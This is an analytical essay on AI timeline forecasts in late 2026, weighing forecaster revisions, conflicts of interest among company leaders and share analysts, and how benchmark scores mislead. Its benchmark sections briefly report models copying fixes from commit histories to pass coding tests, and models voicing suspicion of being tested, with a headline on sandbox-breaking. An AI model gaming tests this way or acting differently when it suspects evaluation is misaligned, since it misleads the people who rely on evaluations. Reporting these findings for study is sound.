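Cunningham and colleagues express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it. Suppose 1% better AI raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better. The product is 0.4, so a 10% improvement in AI leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the last. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a single low one, caused for example by a shortage of chips for experiments, can keep the product below 1.

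By their rough calculation in September, the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be strengthening. METR's result is consistent with this, since AI can speed up research considerably while the product is still below 1.

The evidence that progress is still accelerating comes largely from unreleased models. thezvi notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July. A few months of results from one company can't establish a lasting trend.

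Naam's figures from OpenAI are evidence against these forecasts, because they show AI improving more slowly at real research tasks than METR's trend would predict. They could fit with METR's finding at Anthropic if AI is improving quickly at well-specified tasks (narrow capabilities) but slowly at the rest of research (broad capabilities). The two companies may also differ. If the first explanation is right, the feedback loop will weaken as the easily checked parts of research stop being the bottleneck.

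Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR's staff changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and have no confidence in that conclusion.

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on AI that speeds up AI research. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date doesn't depend on a feedback loop, because if the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach three working months in early 2028. Someone who doubts that AI can sustain its own acceleration therefore needs another reason to reject the mid-2028 date, such as the gap between test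 tasks and real research.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed several prominent forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

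They used several methods, which gave these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
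| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. A flaw in how the company measures progress could shift several of the forecast dates in the same direction.

The earliest date also assumes that the speed-up really is 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Suppose METR's report is five times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. The report would then raise a 4% probability only to 17%, and it would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%. Someone who trusted the August model should therefore still doubt the 1.7-fold figure. Lifland and colleagues instead decided that the model was wrong and are investigating why.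 If they are right, a model that has just failed this badly is a weak basis for a new date.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. The article describes such short timelines as outliers even among people worried about extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years. The headline claim in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", gives no probability.

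thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the recent revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also asks what people had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Anyone who had already taken those statements into account should have moved less in November.

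### A receding date or ordinary updating

The *AI 2027* authors have moved their dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's main revisions concern three different milestones:

| Revision | Milestone | Old median | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Probably in 2027 |

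The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030". Critics could reasonably suspect in January that the date was receding, but his later revisions brought his dates closer, which suggests that he does not habitually keep AGI a fixed distance away.

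Someone who follows the evidence would be expected to revise in both directions, though this doesn't prove that each revision was the right size. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give other reasons for April's change besides the shorter doubling time that Lee emphasised. They added results from new models and switched to METR's newer set of tasks. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Readers can check the doubling time against METR's data, but they can't check whether Opus 4.6 should have impressed him that much.

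Large revisions aren't a fault if the forecaster's ranges were wide. Someone whose 80% range for AGI runs from 2027 to 2050 can move the median by two years when important evidence arrives, though the same move would be embarrassing if the range covered only three years. The August model's chance of under 4% is therefore a better reason for criticism than the changing medians. If METR is right, the model's range for how much AI would speed up research was too narrow, and it erred by predicting progress that was too slow.

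## Who gains from a bold forecast, and how much to discount it

Anthropic supplied most of the data behind the forecasts of November 2026, and investors will pay more for its shares if they believe its research is speeding up. Most people who publish dates for AGI have some stake in what others believe about it. That affects how much their claims are worth as evidence, though it doesn't make them false. Finance researchers have measured the effect of such a stake among share analysts, whose employers often profit from favorable reviews.

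### Who gains from which date

| Who | What they gain from early dates | What they gain from late dates |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Capital, recruits and customers | Less pressure for regulation |
| Investors | A higher price for shares they hold | A lower price for shares they want to buy |
| News outlets | Readers for a dramatic story | Readers for a story about broken promises |
| Safety organisations | Donations and political attention | More time for slow research to pay off |
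| Forecasters with a public position | Vindication, if they predicted early dates | Vindication, if they predicted late ones |
| Sceptics with an audience | Very little | A reputation for seeing through hype |

Company leaders have the most money at stake, and they can also gain from some kinds of regulation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 conversation, Amodei called US limits on chip exports to China "quite essential". He may be right that the limits protect national security, but his support is weak evidence that they do, because they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which gives him another reason to support them.

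Journalists can make a claim bolder without misquoting anyone. In June, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause in AI development. In the post behind the story, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said only that the world should have the option to pause, and that the company expected to join a pause if its competitors verifiably did the same.

People can also have a conflict of interest because of business they hope to win. Agrawal and Chen (2008) make this point in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* about share analysts, whose banks may want to please companies that aren't yet clients. Similarly, an academic who hopes for a grant or a job from an AI company has a reason to soften any criticism of its forecasts.

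### How an interest leads to error

The simplest way is deliberate exaggeration, in which a speaker claims more than he believes.

Interests can also shape sincere beliefs. Someone whose savings and reputation depend on AI arriving soon may look for flaws in every disappointing result but accept the encouraging ones. He believes what he says, so questioning his honesty won't reveal the error.

A group of leaders can be too optimistic even if none of them has changed their mind to suit their interests. Suppose a thousand researchers see the same evidence, and their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030 run from 5% to 60%, with an average of 20%. The people near 60% have the most reason to leave a secure job and start an AI company. The average estimate among founders would then be much higher than 20%.

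Amodei's account of how Anthropic began fits this pattern. He said that he and his future co-founders were among the first at OpenAI to see that more computing power and data made AI better at all kinds of tasks, which many others doubted. They were right, so selecting leaders for their optimism doesn't always produce errors. But it makes agreement among founders weaker evidence than agreement among people who weren't selected that way.

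A company can also mislead by publishing selectively, even if every number it publishes is accurate. Suppose it has five independent measures of how much AI helps its staff, and each has a 20% chance of showing a large gain when there is none. The chance that at least one will show a false gain is then 67%. If the company publishes only that one, outsiders can't tell how many others it left out.

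Penalties for lying would reduce deliberate exaggeration, and requiring companies to publish all their measures would reduce selective publication. Neither would do much about leaders who are sincerely too optimistic.

### Share analysts and their banks' clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter arranges the sale for a fee. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors whether to buy the shares. Analysts at other banks rate many of the same companies without that client to please, so researchers can compare the two groups.

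*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts who helped bring in underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't, which gave them good reason to please clients. Morgan Stanley's policy, according to a memo, was that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

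The table compares the "buy" recommendations of the two groups. Returns are relative to those of companies of similar size.

| | Underwriter's analysts | Other banks' analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of "buy" recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Average return in the 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Average return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Average return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |
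| Share with a positive relative return that year | 41% | 51% |

The gap over the following year was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after adjusting for company size, industry and timing. The underwriters' analysts don't seem to have been less skilled, because 12 of the 14 main banks did better with companies they had not underwritten. Prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation, so investors apparently allowed for some of the bias, but they didn't allow for enough.

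These results don't show whether the analysts were insincere. A company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, and that bank's analysts would then be too optimistic even without pressure. Michaely and Womack asked 26 investment professionals which explanation they found more convincing, and 23 chose the conflict of interest. The 23 included 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had a reason to prefer the innocent explanation. This is suggestive, but the bankers were judging other people's motives.

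Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied companies that were already public and sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. They compared 436 pairs of ratings from underwriters' analysts and other analysts, on a scale from 1 ("strong buy") to 5 ("strong sell"). The underwriters' analysts gave an average rating of 1.74, compared with 2.10 for the others. They told investors to sell in 0.7% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the others.

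However, the two groups forecast almost identical profits for the current year (7.04% and 7.09% of the share price) and slightly different growth over five years (21.3% and 20.7% a year). The bias was therefore clearest in the ratings, which are hard to check because analysts often don't say when they expect a share to rise. A forecast of AGI in ten years is also hard to check if it doesn't define AGI. A company's forecast of next quarter's revenue is easier to check, so readers can trust it more.

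Lin and McNichols found no difference in later returns between the two groups' recommendations. Their result may differ because the companies they studied had longer public records and because they counted returns only while a recommendation was in force. It is well established that the analysts gave more favourable ratings when their employer had a stake, but less certain that investors lost money by following those ratings.

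*Conflict or Credibility* argues that these conflicts of interest helped investors, because favourable research passed on good inside information that companies couldn't easily publish themselves. AI company leaders likewise know about models that outsiders haven't seen, so readers have to weigh that knowledge against what the leaders stand to gain.

### Estimates for railways and roads

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways and 20% for roads. If the estimators had made only honest, random errors, about as many projects should have come in under budget as over it. The estimates also hadn't improved in 70 years, which is surprising if planners were trying to learn from their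 mistakes. The researchers concluded that promoters were misleading the public to get projects approved.

That claim is stronger than it needs to be to explain the data. Governments are more likely to approve a project if its cost estimate is low, so the estimates for approved projects will tend to be too low even if everyone is honest. AI companies compete for funding in a similar way. If investors favour the company that promises AGI soonest, the forecasts of the best-funded companies will tend to be too early.

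### How much weight to give a leader's claim

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most office work within three years. A company leader then announces that it will. The reader estimates a 90% chance that the leader would say this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%.

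An independent assessor who is slower to make bold claims might make the same claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 60%. The table also shows what the reader should conclude if the speaker could have made the claim but didn't.

| Speaker | Chance of making the claim if it is true | Chance if it is false | 20% becomes, if they make it | 20% becomes, if they don't |
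|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Independent assessor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 10% |

When a leader who gains from early dates predicts that AGI will arrive soon, the prediction should barely change a reader's estimate. The estimate should change a lot if he doesn't make that prediction. If he says that AGI is further away than he thought, that statement deserves more attention than his usual predictions.

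A self-interested claim is evidence for the opposite only if the leader is more likely to make it when it is false. This can happen if, for example, a company makes its boldest promises when it is running out of money. The underwriters' analysts did tend to recommend shares that had just fallen. But after Michaely and Womack adjusted for other banks' recommendations, company size and industry, an underwriter's "buy" had no detectable effect on returns over two years, while one from another bank was associated with returns about 30 percentage points higher. The underwriter's advice was close to worthless, but doing the opposite would not have reliably made money.

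Five leaders making the same claim are weaker evidence than five independent sources, because they have similar interests and often rely on the same evidence. Treating them as independent would give a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the probability to 65%. The right figure is probably much closer to the 27% that one leader's claim would give.

The probabilities in these examples are guesses, but a reader can improve them by checking the speaker's record, such as how often similar claims turned out to be false.

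### Amodei and 90% of code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, adding that AI might write essentially all code within a year.

He didn't say whose code he meant. The most charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own, for which there are several later figures. Merged code is code that staff have added to the company's shared codebase.

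| Date | Source | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits (merged code) |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% (merged code) |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% (merged code) |

The October estimate comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and the post's author thinks society is badly underprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. The author therefore had less reason to be harsh on Amodei than a critic who wanted to dismiss those risks would have had.

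Redwood Research concluded that the prediction was probably false and that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months instead of three to six. The May 2026 figure, 14 months after the prediction, fits the later part of that range or a slightly longer wait. Anthropic says its count is conservative, because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more, but they count scripts and experimental code.

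If Amodei meant everyone's code, he was much further off. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft had put its share of AI-written code at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* found about 29% for Python functions written in the US and posted on GitHub. Google's chief executive gave a figure of over 30% the same month as Microsoft. The company figures date from a month after the prediction, so they don't show the share at the deadline, but a rise from 30% to 90% in five months would have been extraordinary.

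The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction at the six-month deadline. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys isn't strong evidence, though this one shows no sign of bias towards Anthropic.

Later assessments were more favorable. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), planned a year earlier as a chance to laugh at the prediction, concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly in putting it too simply. A second Fortune article (2026) called the prediction largely true at Anthropic, but misstated the window as six to nine months, which made Amodei look more accurate than he was.

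Amodei also judged his own prediction generously. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's author found this more worrying than the failed prediction, since a forecaster who doesn't admit errors is less likely to correct the next forecast. But the author also thinks people often misread Amodei. He said only that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year, and some people retold this as a firm prediction.

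Amodei's error was modest. Redwood Research's author reads him as giving roughly a 65% chance to 90% within six months, and so about 35% to the actual outcome. The author thinks his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given that outcome more than twice the probability Amodei did. That is a reason to trust Amodei somewhat less on such questions, but not to ignore him.

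### What a share of code measures

A commenter in *Dario Amodei*, a forum discussion of the prediction, graded it "False in the relevant sense," arguing that lines of code are the wrong measure. Another replied that lines are a natural measure of how much code there is. Both have a point, because an accurate figure for the share of code can still be a poor measure of how much faster programmers work.

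Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day by hand, then starts using AI to add 900 more, each worth a tenth as much as a handwritten line. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team's useful output has risen only from 100 to 190. This is consistent with Redwood Research's guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code. A reader of the post found that hard to believe and expected at least a fourfold gain, since good companies check the quality of the code they merge.

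In July, METR (2026) used economic models of production to estimate how much the extra code had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimated factor is 2.75 to 2.91 if all code is equally valuable, and 2.33 to 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. METR warned that both ranges could be too high, because AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job, and some of the new code might be worth only 5–20% as much as normal code.

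Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The admission makes the rest of its account somewhat more credible, because Anthropic would have gained more by letting readers assume that productivity had also risen eightfold.

### Altman's agents and Musk's cars

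In the January 2025 essay in which he claimed to know how to build AGI, Sam Altman also wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies".

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's prediction as missed. That verdict depends on reading "may" as "will". A lenient grader could also argue that the "first" agents need to have joined only a few companies. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code itself. The change was smaller elsewhere, and by Todd's figures people used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of that year. The prediction is therefore roughly right for AI companies and wrong for most others, and its wording doesn't make clear which he meant.

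Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars are easier to judge as a series. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, he said full autonomy was about a year away or would arrive by the end of the year. Someone who says this every year will say it whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. When fully self-driving cars arrive, his last prediction will come true, but it won't have given anyone a reason to expect them that year.

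AI Forecast Ledger also marks Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed. Only one of the five predictions the site has settled came true. This record is a poor guide to forecasters in general because the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions.

### Grading by deadline and by delay

A grader can check whether an event happened by the predicted date or measure how late it was. Amodei's prediction missed its deadline. If we take 4.5 months as his central guess and 9 to 15 months as the actual wait, the event took about two to three times as long as he predicted. Todd also measures delay, finding that things leaders predict will happen in six months tend to take six to 18 months.

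Each method suits different decisions. A programmer choosing a career in March 2025 would have lost little by believing Amodei, because AI was writing most of Anthropic's code within about a year. A company that laid off most of its programmers that September because of his deadline could have been in serious trouble.

If a leader's predictions consistently took two or three times as long as forecast to come true, a reader could multiply the predicted wait by that factor. But one prediction about code doesn't show that Amodei's AGI dates will slip by the same factor, since AGI depends on much more than writing code.

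Grading by delay also favours forecasters who are too early, because it leaves out predictions of things that never happen, as Mullins's study did. Until the event happens, a forecaster can keep saying that he was right but early. Each time Musk repeats a prediction, the delay is shorter than before, so grading only the latest version would make him look more and more accurate without any change in his judgement.

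Neither method works without a clearly defined event. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The growth is good evidence against his advice about training, but it doesn't show how well AI could read scans in 2021.

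### Actions that cost the speaker something

Bold forecasts are easy to make, so people often look at what forecasters do. If a leader makes a sacrifice that benefits him only if he is right, he probably isn't exaggerating deliberately. But a sincere optimist would make the same sacrifice, so it is better evidence that the leader believes his forecast than that the forecast is true.

A company can spend heavily on chips and data centres without thinking that its bold forecast will probably come true. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $100 billion if AI can do most office work by 2030, and nothing otherwise. Building it is profitable on average if the chance of AI doing so is above 10%, so the decision to build shows only that the company puts the chance higher than that. In reality, a data centre can also earn money by running today's AI, so the company might build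 it even if it put the chance at 2%. Much of the money may also belong to investors and lenders, who can lose more than the leader who made the forecast.

Pausing training also gives competitors a chance to catch up, so a voluntary pause, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, is good evidence that a company thinks its current systems pose a problem serious enough to justify losing time. That belief is also better informed than a forecast for 2030, because staff can test current systems. But AI can be dangerous without being close to AGI, for instance if it is good at breaking into computers and bad at following instructions. A pause is therefore stronger evidence that current systems are dangerous than that AGI will arrive soon, and it also delays AGI a little.

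Holding back a finished product can cost even more. When the interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that a cynic might call Anthropic's stated mission marketing, Amodei replied that the company had delayed its first version of Claude by about six months over safety concerns, shortly before ChatGPT came out. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. But nobody knew beforehand how popular ChatGPT would be, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did. The delay is evidence of sincere concern about safety, but weaker evidence than the eventual loss suggests.

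A company gives up the least when it calls for everyone to slow down, at least until others agree. Anthropic has offered to pause if its competitors do too and there is some way to verify that they have. It says no such verification system exists yet, so the offer commits it to nothing for now. Anthropic could stop on its own today, but it argues that this would mostly let someone else take the lead. The argument is reasonable, but a company that never intended to stop would make it too.

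### Warnings that also advertise

Critics reply that a company's warnings about the dangers of its product are a form of advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Nolan points out that Anthropic warned of self-improving AI just as it was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. An investor could read the warning as a reason to buy shares.

Readers usually trust statements that harm the speaker, but the critics are right that such a warning shouldn't count as one, because it may help the company. It also rests on the same claim about AI's abilities as the company's more optimistic forecasts, so a reader who has already taken those into account should not treat the warning as new evidence of an early date.

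Critics who conclude that the danger is invented go too far. Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them, by putting off cautious customers and encouraging governments to regulate. Amodei and his co-founders held strong views about AI's importance before Anthropic existed, which suggests that at least part of their concern is sincere.

Suppose a company would issue a public warning with probability 0.8 if AI that improves itself were close, and 0.5 if it were not. A reader who saw a 20% chance that such AI was close would raise it to about 29% after the warning. Suppose also that the company would stop training indefinitely, without waiting for its competitors, with probability 0.3 if such AI were close and 0.05 if it were not. That decision alone would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 60%. A company that keeps training may still believe its own warning, because on these figures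 it would keep training 70% of the time even if such AI were close.

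## What counts as evidence for or against rapid growth in capability

Company forecasts and warnings should change a reader's estimate only a little, so the estimate should depend mostly on what AI systems do. An observation counts as evidence to the extent that it is more likely if progress is fast than if it is slow, or the reverse. A new benchmark record is very weak evidence, because companies release so many models, and there are so many benchmarks, that models would keep setting records in either case. The size of the gain is more informative, provided that forecasters of both fast and slow progress have said how large a gain they expect.

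### Predictions made beforehand

Without a written prediction, people can interpret the same ten-point gain as confirmation of rapid progress or as a disappointment, depending on what they already expected.

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI system in an unfamiliar game with no instructions. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that AI systems might need many more moves than people, even in games they solved. It later reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, in one of two test set-ups, used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. This is evidence that AI improved faster than ARC Prize expected. The evidence would be weaker if ARC Prize had decided only after seeing the results that the number of moves mattered.

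### Four different claims

"Rapid growth in capability" can mean that AI scores higher on tests, that it does more useful work, that many people and firms use it, or that it changes the economy. A single observation is rarely evidence for all four.

Suppose an AI system's score on a bookkeeping exam rises from 60% to 95%. The exam supplies tidy records, but real clients send unsorted receipts, so a firm might get little from the improvement. Even if the system can handle those receipts, the accountant who signs the accounts may still check every entry. Other firms may not use the system until their insurer approves it. If every bookkeeper in the country did use it, GDP would still barely change, because bookkeeping is a small part of the economy. GDP could therefore stay flat even if the exam score reflects a real improvement, so neither measure is enough to judge the other.

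### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of unpublished research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

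| Model | Release | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The jump from 38% to 88% is partly due to a change in the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that the June version corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 41 of the original 48.

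We can estimate how much of the 50-point rise came from the correction. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 18 problems. If no model could have got any of the 19 faulty problems right, it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. The correction would then account for about 24 points and better models for the other 26. The faults made AI look less capable than it was, so forecasts based on the 38% in March started too low. Digital Applied (2026), an agency blog, reports Epoch AI's finding that all models scored higher on the new version while the rankings stayed similar. We would expect this if the faults had lowered every model's score.

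Leaked answers could also have inflated the scores, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set. If its models had trained on those solutions, they should have done better on those 28 problems than on the 20 whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Instead, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 and 50% of the 20, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%, although its maker, Anthropic, had no access to the solutions.

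The gain is therefore mostly real. It is strong evidence of rapid progress on mathematics problems that have a definite answer, but weak evidence about work that has no definite answer.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks in programming tests

SWE-bench Verified gives an AI system real bugs from open-source projects and tests its fixes. The projects are public, so a model may have seen the correct fix during training. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

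OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model can still pass such a test by writing the exact fix the test's author had in mind, which is easiest if the model saw that fix in training. Scores much above 84% may therefore reflect memory as much as skill.

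OpenAI recommended that researchers switch to the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

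Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, relays an experiment by Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions had retrieved the fix from the commit history or the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The retrieved fixes had supplied about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them cost only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without help. Copying inflated the score, though by much less than the 63% suggests. (Cursor has a competing model, which fell by a similar amount.)

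Leaked answers and faulty tasks are both hard to correct for in a trend. Leaks probably make progress look too fast, because newer models have seen more of the web and are better at finding answers. Faulty tasks make progress look too slow near the top of a benchmark's range, where few valid problems remain unsolved. A forecaster who extrapolates from scores with both faults can't know which error is larger.

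### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

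Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness tests models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with its maker's own tools. But measuring growth requires keeping the harness fixed. In the Standard harness, the record rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in late July and 62.7% for Astra in early September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, which overstates the gain from the better model by 37 points.

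OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much the harness affects scores. If the same tripling applied to Sol's official score of 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23% with OpenAI's settings. Progress was fast whether we compare 7.8% with 62.7% or 23% with 99.9%.

It is less clear how general the improvement was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. It did worse in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.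 Private tests like his are a good check on any sudden jump in a public score.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world situations.

Smaller differences in conditions affect ordinary product launches too. OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which an older model had taken over from Fable. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, including the other nine could change its score by up to 3.7 points either way. Astra would still lead, but perhaps by only two points.

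Evaluators face a similar choice when a model's safeguards block a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that some count the refusal as a failure, while others let an older model answer. In Artificial Analysis's tests, about 8% of Claude Fable 5's tasks went to an older model, so this choice could change a score by several points even if the model stayed the same.

A newer difficulty is that models may recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two latest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The problem matters most for safety tests, since a model has less reason to change its answer to a mathematics problem when it suspects a test.

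### Saturated benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 means it solved 40 of 41 problems. Both a slightly better successor and a vastly better one would score 100%, so that score is about equally likely whether progress slows down or speeds up. If the record then stays flat through 2027, that won't be evidence that progress has stopped or that it has continued.

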